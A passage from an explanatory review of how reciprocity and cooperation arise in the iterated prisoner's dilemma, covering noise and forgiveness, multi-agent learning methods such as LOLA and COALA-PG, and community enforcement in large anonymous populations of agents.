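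A more flexible agent estimates what kind of partner it has. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent that values its partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is the same kind of agent. This belief starts at 50 percent, and the agent updates it after each move, allowing for mistakes. One defection from a partner with a good record therefore changes the agent's behaviour little.

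In simulated populations without this agent, permanent defection won at all but the lowest error rates. When the agent was included, cooperation survived at much higher error rates, and the agent was the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. However, its initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player in the simulation, an advantage that a real agent might lack. It was also more sensitive to misperceptions than to slips. In a version where agents met only once and judged each other by watching, cooperation could survive slip rates above 20 percent, but selfish agents took over when about 7.5 percent of observations were wrong.

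### How much forgiveness is right?

Frequent errors might seem to call for more forgiveness, but they also reduce the amount that is safe. A player has a reason to cooperate only if its partner's next move depends on what it does now, and slips weaken that connection. Suppose both players slip with probability ε in a long game. A generous player is then more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection by (1 − g)(1 − 2ε). With the standard payoffs, a deliberate defection against a player who means to cooperate gains 2 − ε points on average, and the partner's cooperation in the next round is worth 3 + ε. Deliberate defection does not pay if

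(1 − g)(1 − 2ε) ≥ (2 − ε)/(3 + ε).

| Slip rate | Largest safe forgiveness | Cooperation rate of two such players |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.33 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.29 | 86% |
| 10% | 0.23 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.06 | 54% |

At a slip rate of 20 percent, generous tit-for-tat can barely improve on the 50 percent cooperation of plain tit-for-tat. Ioannou (2013), in *Coevolution Of Finite Automata With Errors*, found a similar pattern when a genetic algorithm evolved small programs that made both kinds of error. As errors became more likely, the programs that prevailed were simpler, cooperated less and tolerated fewer defections.

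The right amount of forgiveness also depends on which strategies the other players use, not only on how many of them defect. Even a cooperative partner can exploit forgiveness by accident. Yi and colleagues give the example of a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row, paired with a win-stay lose-shift player. The two can settle into a four-round cycle that averages 1.5 points per round for the forgiving player and 2.75 for the other, and neither player's rule would break the cycle.

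### Why no strategy is permanently safe

A strategy can be a best reply to itself and still be replaced in a population. In a population of tit-for-tat players without errors, for example, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so they can spread by chance. The more common they become, the more vulnerable the population is to defectors.

This can happen to any strategy if δ is high enough. Players who all use the same strategy meet only some of the possible histories of play. A mutant that acts as they do in those histories, but differently in all others, earns the same payoff and can spread by chance. A third strategy can then invade by provoking the mutant's different response. Permanent defectors are vulnerable too, because a mutant that would return cooperation acts just like them until a cooperator arrives. *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*,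 an article by García and van Veelen that Knight and colleagues cite, states this conclusion in its title.

Slips can close this route, because they eventually produce every history and so expose any difference in behaviour. Boerlijst and colleagues report Sugden's proof that when slips are rare but possible and δ is below 1, any departure from contrite tit-for-tat lowers the player's payoff. The proof does not cover misperceptions, which stop contrite players from cooperating reliably even with each other.

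Boerlijst and colleagues also ran simulations that included slips and strategies based on standing. With T raised to 5.5, 79 of 100 runs that started from permanent defectors ended with contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it. Only 11 of those 79 ended with contrite tit-for-tat alone, because relatives that scored almost the same kept accumulating. The other 21 runs ended with Remorse or its relatives. A player using Remorse cooperates only after mutual cooperation or when it is at fault. The outcome seemed to depend on which type first became common enough.

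Chance matters even more in a small population. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated populations of ten, in which a newcomer can take over even if it scores slightly worse than the players it replaces. One strategy then makes it easier for the next to take over, and the population can cycle through strategies, so they measured each type's success by its long-run average share of the population.

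## Do learning agents discover reciprocity with a fixed partner?

The strategies in the previous two sections do not change during play. The trained strategies that did well in the 272-strategy tournament had finished learning before it began. When two agents learn while playing each other, each must adapt to a partner whose behaviour keeps changing, and simple learners usually end up defecting.

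### Why independent learners end up defecting

An independent learner tries different moves and shifts towards those that have earned the most. Suppose its partner is also new to the game and cooperates half the time, regardless of what the learner does. With the standard payoffs, cooperation then earns 1.5 points a round on average and defection earns 3, so the learner defects more often. The partner does too, for the same reason. Once both defect, a learner that tries cooperating earns 0 instead of 1, and neither learner sees any cooperation to reciprocate.

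Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, work out how responsive a partner must be for a player to gain by cooperating. In their version of the game, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Each player cooperates with probability p after the partner cooperates and with probability q after the partner defects. The difference p − q measures how strongly a player responds to its partner. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for a player who ignores its partner's moves.

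Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and q after the learner defects. In a very long game, each extra act of cooperation lowers the learner's payoff by c and brings, on average, p − q extra acts of cooperation from the partner, each worth b. Cooperating more therefore raises the learner's payoff only if p − q is greater than c/b. If c/b is 1/2, only one in eight partners with random p and q meets this condition, and the learner gains by cooperating less with the rest.

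Once learners are defecting, they then have difficulty returning to cooperation. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, q falls first, as learners stop cooperating after a defection. Cooperation soon becomes so rare that p hardly affects anyone's payoff, so learners have almost no incentive to raise p.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran pairs of independent learners in a game with δ = 0.96, where mutual cooperation pays −1 a round and mutual defection −2. Each learner repeatedly made the small change to its strategy that would most increase its own payoff. After training, 50 such pairs averaged −1.98 a round, so they defected almost all the time. The paper also classes 20.8 percent of the learners' play as tit-for-tat. This may be because a learner that always defects does what tit-for-tat would do whenever its partner has just defected.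 It cannot mean that a fifth of the pairs cooperated, since the average would then have been about −1.8.

The same learner could learn to cooperate with a partner that already played tit-for-tat, because that partner's p − q is 1. But when both partners are new learners, neither has a reason to adopt tit-for-tat first.

### What memory, learning rate and exploration change

Many experiments use Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of how much it expects each move to earn in each situation. After every round it revises the entry for the move it made:

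new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α determines how quickly new results replace old ones. The agent usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by choosing at random.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, were early to apply this method to the repeated game. They considered it well suited to playing an unknown opponent because it needs no model of the environment. They varied how the learners explored and how they stored their estimates. Foerster and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their finding that independent learning does not lead to cooperation.

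Later work has found exceptions. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which two Q-learners explored in 1 percent of rounds. The pair cooperated at a high rate when α was low, so that they kept past experience, and δ was high, so that they gave weight to future payoffs. When α was high or δ was low, their coordination tended to break down and defection took over, though pairs with a low α and a low δ still cooperated to some extent.

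The successful pairs used win-stay lose-shift, not tit-for-tat. Win-stay lose-shift is stable when 2R > T + P. The payoffs used (R = 1, T = 1.2, P = 0, S = −0.2) easily meet this condition, but the standard payoffs narrowly fail it, so the same learners might not cooperate in the standard game.

A learner's memory limits which strategies it can find. If the table records only the learner's own last move, as in many early studies, the learner cannot copy its partner. A record of both players' last moves is enough to play tit-for-tat or win-stay lose-shift. Zheng and colleagues report that learning agents with a two-round memory discovered a new reciprocal strategy that beat most known strategies in pairwise play.

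*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners can reach win-stay lose-shift. In one phase of learning, both players defect after mutual cooperation and cooperate after mutual defection. Because they defect together, each earns P and never T. The estimated value of defecting falls until cooperating looks better, and they keep cooperating from then on. The proof depends on several assumptions. For three of these, the learners did not reach this strategy in simulations where that assumption was broken.

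Learning agents create their own noise when they explore. An exploratory defection has the same effect as a slip, because the partner cannot tell why it happened. An agent that chooses at random in 1 percent of rounds reverses its preferred move in 0.5 percent. If they kept exploring at this rate, two agents that had learned tit-for-tat would average 2.25 points in the long run, while two using win-stay lose-shift would average about 2.98. If the tit-for-tat pair eventually stopped exploring, they would stay in whatever pattern the last exploratory move had left, and only a quarter of such pairs would be cooperating.

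But agents that explore too little may never discover cooperation. If two learners both prefer to defect and each explores by picking a move at random in 1 percent of rounds, they cooperate in the same round once in 40,000 rounds on average. Exploring in 10 percent of rounds raises this to once in 400. More exploration makes cooperation easier to find, but it also makes tit-for-tat break down more often.

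### Anticipating how the partner will learn

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, gives an agent a reason to become responsive. Let θ1 and θ2 be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, such as their probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. V1 and V2 are the agents' expected total payoffs. An independent learner adjusts θ1 to increase V1(θ1, θ2) and treats θ2 as constant. A LOLA agent maximises its payoff after the partner's next learning step:

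V1(θ1, θ2 + η∇₂V2(θ1, θ2)).

Here ∇₂V2 is the direction in which a small change to θ2 would most increase the partner's own payoff, and η is the size of the partner's step. The agent first predicts this step and then calculates how changing θ1 would alter it. It weighs each alteration by its effect on V1, which gives the update

change in θ1 = α∇₁V1 + αη(∇₂V1)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V2.

The first term is the independent learner's update, where α is now the agent's own step size. The second term credits the agent for influencing its partner. If agent 1 starts to return cooperation for cooperation, agent 2 gains more by cooperating, so agent 2's next update moves towards cooperation, which benefits agent 1.

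Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 in the game where two independent learners averaged −1.98, and Foerster and colleagues class 81 percent of the LOLA agents' play as tit-for-tat. When the agents used estimates from sampled games instead of exact calculations, they averaged −1.17. Against an independent learner, a LOLA agent scored −1.28, better than its partner's −1.54 and the −1.98 from two independent learners.

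This version of LOLA needs the partner's exact parameters, the partner's payoffs and an assumed learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the partner's strategy from its moves instead of using its parameters, but still needs the payoffs and the assumed learning rule. They used the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid collecting coins. An agent earns a point for any coin, but its partner loses two points if the coin is the partner's colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters took their own colour about 80 percent of the time. Those using estimates cooperated less, taking their own colour about 60 percent of the time. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

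When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to influence the other without adapting in return. *LOQA* (2024) describes several attempts to fix LOLA, including one that blends LOLA with a more stable update and one that tries to make the two agents' assumptions consistent.

### When influence leads to cooperation

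*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes methods like LOLA, which calculate the partner's update, from methods that learn by watching how the partner changes. M-FOS and COALA-PG are of the second kind. M-FOS was designed to look further ahead than LOLA. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) developed COALA-PG to work without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule.

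A COALA-PG agent plays a series of games with a partner that updates its strategy between games. The agent remembers the whole series, and its training credits each move with payoffs from both the current game and later ones. It can therefore learn that a move now changes what the partner does later. The partner usually learns from many games in parallel, so a single move has only a small effect on it. The method compensates by adding these small effects together.

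An agent that can influence its partner may not cooperate fairly. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents extorted independent learners, making cooperation the partner's best option but keeping most of the gains for themselves. But when two agents that had learned to extort then trained against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate more, so both became cooperative.

Cooperation depended on the mix of training partners. Agents trained against both independent learners and other learning-aware agents cooperated with each other, even if they began by always defecting. A group made up only of learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, because these agents need independent learners to discover that their moves can change a partner's future behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues found the same pattern with neural networks that had to work out from the moves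 what kind of partner they faced.

This also helps to explain LOLA's success. LOLA can simulate several of its partner's learning steps. If it simulates only a few, the simulated partner still resembles the real LOLA agent it is playing against. After many steps, the simulated partner has become an independent learner that has already given in to extortion. Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other and earned low payoffs. An independent learner trained against one of these agents ended up cooperating on unfair terms.

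In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning came to cooperate with each other, without any special rule for influencing partners. This happened with both learning algorithms they tried. The agents were neural networks that remembered every round of each 100-round game. Each agent played half of its training games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

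Removing the fixed strategies led to mutual defection instead, and so did telling each agent at the start who its partner was. The second result shows that more information about a partner can make cooperation less likely. An agent without this information has to adapt during the game, which lets another learner influence it. Weis and colleagues checked this by freezing an adaptive agent and training a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, and two agents trained this way moved towards cooperation when they played each other.

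Wolfe and Plotkin found that ordinary learners in a population can also reach cooperation if their learning rates vary widely. Each of 2,500 learners used a single strategy against everyone and adjusted it to improve its average payoff. They ended up defecting permanently when they all learned at the same rate, but approached generous tit-for-tat when their rates varied widely. Slow learners were still returning cooperation when the fast ones had stopped forgiving defections, which left enough responsive players to make cooperation worthwhile again.

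With c/b at 1/2, the population settled on forgiving half of all defections, the largest safe amount under the previous section's formula. Everyone's p − q then equals c/b, so no player's payoff depends on its own strategy, and a small disturbance can upset the balance. In 500 simulations with random disturbances, populations with varied learning rates always returned to reciprocating cooperation, and those with equal rates never did.

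These learners know exactly which change would most improve their average payoff, though they do not need to know how others learn. A real agent would have to estimate that change from play. The result also does not show that two agents can do the same alone. When small random changes were added to the updates, even a population with equal learning rates learned something like generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair still ended up defecting.

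### Partners the agents have not trained with

Cooperation between agents trained together may depend on habits that only they share. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* by running a tournament between nine learning methods, with the standard payoffs. Each pair played 50 matches of 20 rounds, and the learners could update between matches.

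Their own method, DUOS, trains a neural network to decide how an agent should change its strategy after each match. During training, the network's partners include copies of itself, independent learners and fixed strategies, with agents trained to exploit it added later. After training, it uses only the moves it has seen and its own payoffs.

The table shows six of the nine methods. SHAPER is another method that learns from observed play. The scores are points per round and include the early matches, when the agents were still adapting.

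| Method | What it uses about the partner during play | Average against other methods | Score against the independent learner | Independent learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | Observed moves | 2.18 | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| LOLA with an estimated partner | Observed moves, payoffs, assumed learning rule | 1.96 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| SHAPER | Observed moves | 1.94 | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| M-FOS | Exact strategy | 1.91 | 3.88 | 1.08 |
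| Independent learner | Exact strategy | 1.64 | – | – |
| COALA-PG (reconstruction) | Observed moves | 1.54 | 2.02 | 1.93 |

After training, newer methods can work without knowing the partner's parameters, payoffs or learning rule. DUOS scored higher than methods that had more information. But it still needs information about its partners during training, when the researchers calculate payoffs from both players' strategies.

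The tournament gives much weaker support for reciprocity between strangers. Mutual cooperation would have earned each player 3 points, but no pair of different methods reached that average. The best pair, LOLA and the independent learner, averaged 2.75 between them. DUOS averaged only 1.93 against the seven other methods besides the independent learner, and LOLA averaged 1.83 against the corresponding seven.

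DUOS cooperates far more with copies of itself than with an independent learner. In games between copies, both cooperated in 93.4 percent of rounds, rising to 99.8 percent at the end, and versions from separate training runs also learned to cooperate with each other. Against the independent learner, DUOS was cooperating in 16.4 percent of rounds by the end, while its partner cooperated in 92.9 percent. When Lee and colleagues replayed these games with DUOS using its final strategy throughout, the partner cooperated in 14.1 percent of rounds. The partner's high cooperation therefore depended on how DUOS changed its strategy over time, and tit-for-tat could not exploit a partner in this way.

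Lee and colleagues also tried to reproduce earlier results before admitting methods to the tournament. Their reconstruction of COALA-PG learned to exploit independent learners, as in the original paper, but did not reproduce the training with mixed partners that had led to cooperation. No code for COALA-PG was available, so the reconstruction may differ from the original. LOQA reproduced its published behaviour in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none with those in the released code. Advantage Alignment, a newer method, failed in all six runs. Cooperation between learners may therefore depend on training details that a developer would find hard to control.

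### When moves go wrong or stay hidden

Exploration usually declines during training, but other errors can continue. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) built an agent that estimates whether a defection was deliberate. It is given the slip rate and learns how its partner's intended moves depend on earlier play. They compared it with a similar agent that treats every move as intended. Each test lasted 5,000 rounds, with the standard payoffs and a slip rate between 0 and 25 percent.

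Against tit-for-tat, the agent that inferred intentions did better at most slip rates, losing its advantage only at around 25 percent. When it played a copy of itself, it cooperated almost perfectly without slips and kept a clear advantage at a slip rate of 5 percent. Between slip rates of 10 and 15 percent, mutual cooperation fell sharply to about a quarter of rounds. The simpler agents declined gradually and scored higher at 15 percent.

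The collapse follows from how the agents interpret defections. If slips occur at rate ε, a single defection is more likely to be a slip than deliberate only if the agent was already more than 1 − ε confident that its partner meant to cooperate. At a slip rate of 10 percent, the agent must have been more than 90 percent confident. An agent that looks several rounds ahead also has to consider whether its partner will keep cooperating throughout. A 90 percent chance of cooperation in each round becomes 53 percent over six rounds and 48 percent over seven. Once this falls below half, the agent retaliates, which makes its partner less confident in turn. Tit-for-tat has no beliefs about its partner, so this mutual loss of confidence cannot start when an agent plays against it.

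Against win-stay lose-shift, both types of agent learned to defect continually as soon as there were any slips. They still scored well, because constant defection earns an average of 3 against this partner, the same as mutual cooperation. A high score therefore does not show that a learner has discovered reciprocity.

These tests covered only slips, but agents face a harder problem if they cannot see a helpful act at all. Malenfant and Richards (2025) studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using a task with two agents, two locked doors and one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. For that to happen, the first agent has to drop the key after using it, but the second cannot tell whether the other agent left the key or nobody has used it yet.

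An agent loses nothing by leaving the key, so it has no temptation to defect as it would in the prisoner's dilemma. Even so, every learning algorithm in the initial tests earned the shared reward less often than agents moving at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem, but giving them a record of their own last action helped. With that record, agents trained by a basic policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, did much better than chance, though their results varied widely. Several algorithms that were more specialised still failed.

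Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation with a LOLA-inspired correction that accounts for how an agent's own learning affects the shared reward. The agent doesn't need access to the other agent's strategy, but it must be able to separate the shared reward from its individual one. The agents in this task learn to help without ever seeing who helped them. Tit-for-tat could not do this, because it needs to see a partner's move to copy it.

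## Why does reciprocity weaken in a large population of strangers?

Tit-for-tat deters defection because the partner can retaliate in the next round. If players keep changing partners within a large population, retaliation may come much later, hit the wrong player or never come. How much this matters depends on whether the players can recognise each other.

### Recognised partners who rarely meet

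Suppose N players form random pairs in each round, recognise each other and remember all their past meetings. Each player can then play a separate game of tit-for-tat with every other player. The chance of meeting the same partner in the next round is p = 1/(N − 1).

As in a fixed pair, one defection gains 2 points and later costs 3, but here the cost comes only when the two meet again. That happens after exactly k rounds with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹p, and a payoff k rounds away counts δᵏ times as much as one now. Adding up all the possible delays gives the weight of the next meeting:

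w = δp + δ²(1 − p)p + δ³(1 − p)²p + … = δp/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

A player gains nothing by alternating between defection and cooperation if 3w ≥ 2, which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/(2 + p). The threshold for deterring permanent defection is lower, at δ = 1/(1 + p).

| Players (N) | Chance of the same partner next round | Smallest δ | Expected rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 3 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 201 |
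| 1,001 | 0.001 | 0.9995 | 2,001 |

(The odd totals keep p simple. With 100 or 1,000 players, δ is the same to the digits shown.)

At the threshold, players expect to play 2N − 1 rounds in total, including two more with their current partner. Tit-for-tat therefore needs the same number of repeat meetings whatever the size of the population, but in a large population these take far longer to happen.

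A permanent defector can do very well in the meantime. In 100 rounds among 1,000 tit-for-tat players, it meets about 95 different partners and earns T from each of them the first time they meet. It averages about 4.8 points a round, while the others earn about 3.

### Copying a stranger's last move

When partners are anonymous, a player cannot single out the one who defected, but it can still copy its previous partner's move. If A defects against B, B then defects against its next partner, who defects against somebody else, and so on until the defection gets back to A. Each player's move becomes its partner's next move, so without slips the number of defections in the population never changes.

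The player due to defect next has a 1 in N − 1 chance of meeting A in each round. Retaliation therefore takes as long to reach A as it would from a recognised partner, and the threshold is again δ ≥ 2/(2 + p). Removing recognition does not weaken the incentive to cooperate, but innocent players now suffer most of the retaliation.

Anonymity makes slips much more harmful. When players recognise each other, a slip affects only the later meetings of one pair, but when they copy strangers, it affects somebody in every later round. In a group of 101 players who expect to play 200 rounds and slip in 1 percent of their moves, players average about 2.97 points a round if they recognise each other and 2.42 if they copy strangers.

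### Contagion as a threat

Anonymous players can make a stronger threat than tit-for-tat does. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when players know only what has happened to them. Under the contagion strategy, a player cooperates until someone defects in one of its own meetings, then defects against everyone forever.

After A defects against B, both defect in the next round, usually against two new partners. Four players defect in the round after that, then about eight. In a population of 1,000, defection reaches half the players in about ten rounds and almost everyone in thirteen. With the standard payoffs, A gains 2 points whenever it meets a player who is still cooperating and loses 2 whenever it meets another defector. If δ is high enough, the later losses outweigh the early gains.

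The next table compares the smallest δ that deters defection under each approach. The contagion figures for the larger populations are approximate and come from tracing the average spread of defection.

| Players | Tit-for-tat with recognised partners | Contagion among strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.93 |

With 1,000 players, contagion takes an expected 14 rounds and tit-for-tat about 2,000, because the time contagion takes to reach everyone grows only with the logarithm of the population.

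The threat works only if players are willing to carry it out. Pei (2023) explains in the course notes *Lecture 16* why they may not be. A player who has just seen the first defection knows that almost everyone else is still cooperating. By continuing to cooperate, the player can slow the spread of defection and keep meeting cooperative partners for longer. Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming that a player loses a great deal by cooperating with a defector, but the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

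Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved the problem by making the punishment milder. All players see the same random number in each round, and if it is above a cutoff, everyone goes back to cooperating. Ellison sets the cutoff so that the punishment is just severe enough to deter the first defection. Once defection has started to spread, one more defector speeds it up by less than the first one did. Players then gain less from slowing the spread than from defecting immediately, so they carry out the punishment. With 1,000 players and a discount factor δ of 0.9995, they would return to cooperating after about 14 rounds on average.

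Ellison also found a way to do without the random number. The players treat their rounds as several separate games, so that every tenth round, for example, belongs to the same game. They punish a defection only in the game where it occurred, and the threat is milder because that game's next round is further away.

Contagion also relies on defection always being the better choice in the short run, as it is in the prisoner's dilemma. Pei gives the example of a market in which a buyer earns 1 by trusting an honest seller, loses 1 by trusting a dishonest one and earns 0 by refusing to trade. A buyer cheated by one seller still expects the next to be honest and would earn less by refusing to trade, so the contagion stops with the first victim. Later work found equilibria for such markets, but they use delayed punishments and are more complicated.

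### What mistakes do to contagion

Under Kandori's strategy, a single slip eventually ends all cooperation. The danger grows with the population, because more players make more slips. If 1,000 players each slip once in 100,000 moves, the first slip comes after about 100 rounds, and nearly everyone is defecting about 13 rounds later.

Ellison's amnesty lets the population return to cooperation after a slip. Ellison proved that cooperation can survive a small amount of noise with little loss of payoff, but the larger the population, the rarer slips must be. If 1,000 players each slip once in a million moves, a slip occurs about every 1,000 rounds and an amnesty follows about 14 rounds later, so they cooperate more than 98 percent of the time. If they each slip in 1 percent of moves, about ten slips occur every round, and defection starts spreading again right after each amnesty. In the version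 without a random number, slips eventually end cooperation for good, though patient players still earn nearly the full cooperative payoff if slips are rare enough.

*Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes* (Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2024) studies communities with more frequent errors. In its model, an interaction can fail even when both players cooperate, and it always fails if either defects. Players can see whether their partner's past interactions succeeded, but not why one failed. The best strategy, within a broad class, is a tolerant form of contagion in which a cooperator sometimes keeps cooperating after a failure and otherwise defects permanently.

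Even this strategy can sustain cooperation only if s ≥ 4g/(1 + g)², where g = (T − R)/(R − P) measures the temptation to defect. With the standard payoffs, g is 1, so s must also be 1 and any noise rules out cooperation. If T were 3.4 instead of 5, g would be 0.2, and a community of sufficiently patient players whose cooperation succeeded 80 percent of the time could earn about 87 percent of the full cooperative payoff.

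Fudenberg and Wolitzky also show that noise reduces payoffs faster in a community than in a fixed partnership. In both cases, an error leads some players to start defecting, but in a community the defection also spreads to players who had nothing to do with the error.

An amnesty does not help against a permanent defector, who starts the contagion again in the next round. Ellison recognised this, writing that in large populations the assumption that every player is rational may be "both very important to the conclusions and fairly implausible".

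### Cooperation among patient, rational strangers

A folk theorem in game theory shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in equilibrium, including full cooperation. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves a very general folk theorem for strangers. If everyone is rational and patient enough, anonymous players can achieve essentially any payoffs they could achieve if they all saw every move and knew who made it. They need only their own memories and the ability to count rounds.

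In this method, the players communicate through their moves. Each player has scheduled turns to send a message. For example, a player might send a 1 by defecting for a long stretch and then cooperating for an equally long one, and send a 0 by doing the reverse. The others normally cooperate throughout, so they can read the message from the half in which they saw a defection. By pooling what they observed, the players can work out who broke the rules. In later rounds, they can follow a plan that requires the offender to cooperate more often than the others.

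This would be extremely slow. In a population of 1,000, a player takes about 7,500 rounds on average to meet everyone, and sending a single 0 or 1 takes roughly twice as long. Deb and colleagues fix the population size first and then ask how patient its members must be. In a very large population, δ has to be very close to 1. They call their construction "much too complicated" to describe real behaviour and present the theorem as a benchmark for what is possible.

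The construction may also be fragile. It builds on "belief-free" equilibria, in which a player's strategy is a best reply whatever it believes about the others' past observations. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, shows that such equilibria are not robust to small changes in how potential opponents behave.

### Why a few permanent defectors can end cooperation

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, drop the assumption that everyone is rational. In their model, each player independently has a fixed probability of being a permanent defector, and players who aren't choose their strategies rationally. They prove that cooperation disappears in every equilibrium as an anonymous population grows, no matter how patient the players are.

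If 1,000 players each have a 1 percent chance of being a permanent defector, there will be ten such defectors on average, but seven or thirteen would not be surprising. If there are ten and one of the rational players also decides to defect in every round, the population will behave exactly as if there had been eleven from the start.

If players agreed to stop cooperating once there were more than, say, ten defectors, a player considering defection would not know how many other defectors there were, and its own choice would rarely take the total from ten to eleven. Its decision would therefore have little effect on how the others could be expected to behave, even if everyone could see the total number of defections in each round.

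Let Δ be the probability of the single most likely number of permanent defectors among the other players. It limits how much one player's switch to permanent defection can change the others' behaviour. If the payoffs are scaled so that T is 1 and S is 0, the proof has three steps:

1. In equilibrium, a rational player must not gain by switching to permanent defection. Since the switch changes the others' behaviour so little, a rational player can earn at most Δ less than a permanent defector does.
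2. Whenever a rational player cooperates, it expects to earn less than a permanent defector does in that round, by at least some amount c. With the standard payoffs, c is about 0.2 in a large population.
3. Rational players can therefore cooperate in at most a fraction (1 + c)Δ/c of rounds, which here is about 6Δ.

The table applies this limit to populations in which each player has a 1 percent chance of being a permanent defector.

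| Players | Expected permanent defectors | Δ | Most that rational players can cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.13 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 24% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 2% |

Making the players more patient does not help, because δ does not appear in the formula. The folk theorem gives the opposite answer because it assumes no permanent defectors, so any unexpected defection is a sign that somebody has broken the rules.

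The upper limit on cooperation is weak in smaller populations. With 1,000 players it still allows a good deal of cooperation, and with fewer than about six expected defectors it doesn't restrict cooperation at all at the standard payoffs. But players may not be able to cooperate as much as the limit allows. Kandori's contagion strategy, for instance, fails with a single permanent defector.

### How far the result reaches

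The argument assumes that players are unsure how many permanent defectors there are. If they knew there were exactly ten, they would notice an eleventh and could all respond. It also assumes that players mix fairly evenly. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the proof to uneven matching, but with the standard payoffs this requires that no pair be more than about 1.4 times as likely to meet as any other. The proof therefore doesn't cover players who deal mostly with a few regular partners.

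Anonymity matters most because players in this theorem have to choose their moves without knowing whom they are facing, so they cannot punish a defector without also punishing everybody else. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), players can identify their partners before moving, so rational players can cooperate with each other and defect only against known defectors. If everyone can see all past moves and is patient enough, this strategy works in a population of any size, even with permanent defectors in it.

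Identification is not enough to sustain cooperation that mainly benefits third parties. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, raises its partner's by 3 and raises every other player's by X. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation still collapses in large populations if X is more than 1, which is half the difference between the partner's gain and the cooperator's loss. A defector still benefits when other players cooperate with each other, so they can punish it enough only by giving up cooperation altogether. Agents that avoid overloading a shared service could face this problem, because their restraint makes the service run better for everyone, including the agents that overload it.

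For similar reasons, voluntary rewards for contributors cannot sustain contributions to a public good in a large population with permanent defectors, but compulsory fines for non-contributors can.

The assumption that everyone sees every move is also unrealistic. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, consider players who recognise their partners but see only what happens in their own meetings. If each player has a small chance of being a permanent defector, the outcome depends on how the expected number of rounds, 1/(1 − δ), compares with the population size. Each pair can sustain cooperation by itself when players expect many more rounds than there are players, but cooperation disappears when they expect far fewer. This agrees with the rematching calculation, in which tit-for-tat required 2N − 1 expected rounds.

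Players in a large population of strangers cannot warn each other about defectors quickly enough through their moves. Each move conveys at most one bit, such as a yes or a no, and reporting on N players takes a number of bits proportional to N. Letting partners talk before they move removes this limit. They can share lists of known defectors, so news about any player reaches everyone in a number of rounds proportional to log N.

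### Open populations of agents

If anyone can add an agent to a market, the operator must allow for the possibility that some agents will always defect. Some developers may write such agents deliberately, and others may release faulty ones. As the previous section showed, independent learners also often learn to defect without anyone intending it. The conditions of the anonymous theorem are therefore plausible in a large open market where agents cannot identify their partners.

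The assumption that each agent has an independent chance of being a permanent defector fits agents from many developers better than it fits thousands of copies of one model. If all the copies either defected or cooperated together, one extra defector would be easy to notice. But if some copies also malfunctioned independently, a deliberate defector could go unnoticed among them.

For reciprocity to work in a large population of strangers, agents need to know whom they are facing before they move, and this helps only if a defector cannot return under a new name. They also need either to meet the same partners often or to learn how those partners have treated others. Making agents more patient, or having them remember more about anonymous encounters, would not solve the problem.

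An operator can make repeat meetings more common by dividing the market into fixed groups. Among 1,000 agents that recognise each other but share no information, tit-for-tat requires an expected 1,999 rounds. In groups of ten, tit-for-tat requires only 19, but each agent can deal with only nine others.

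## What happens when a defector can return under a new name?

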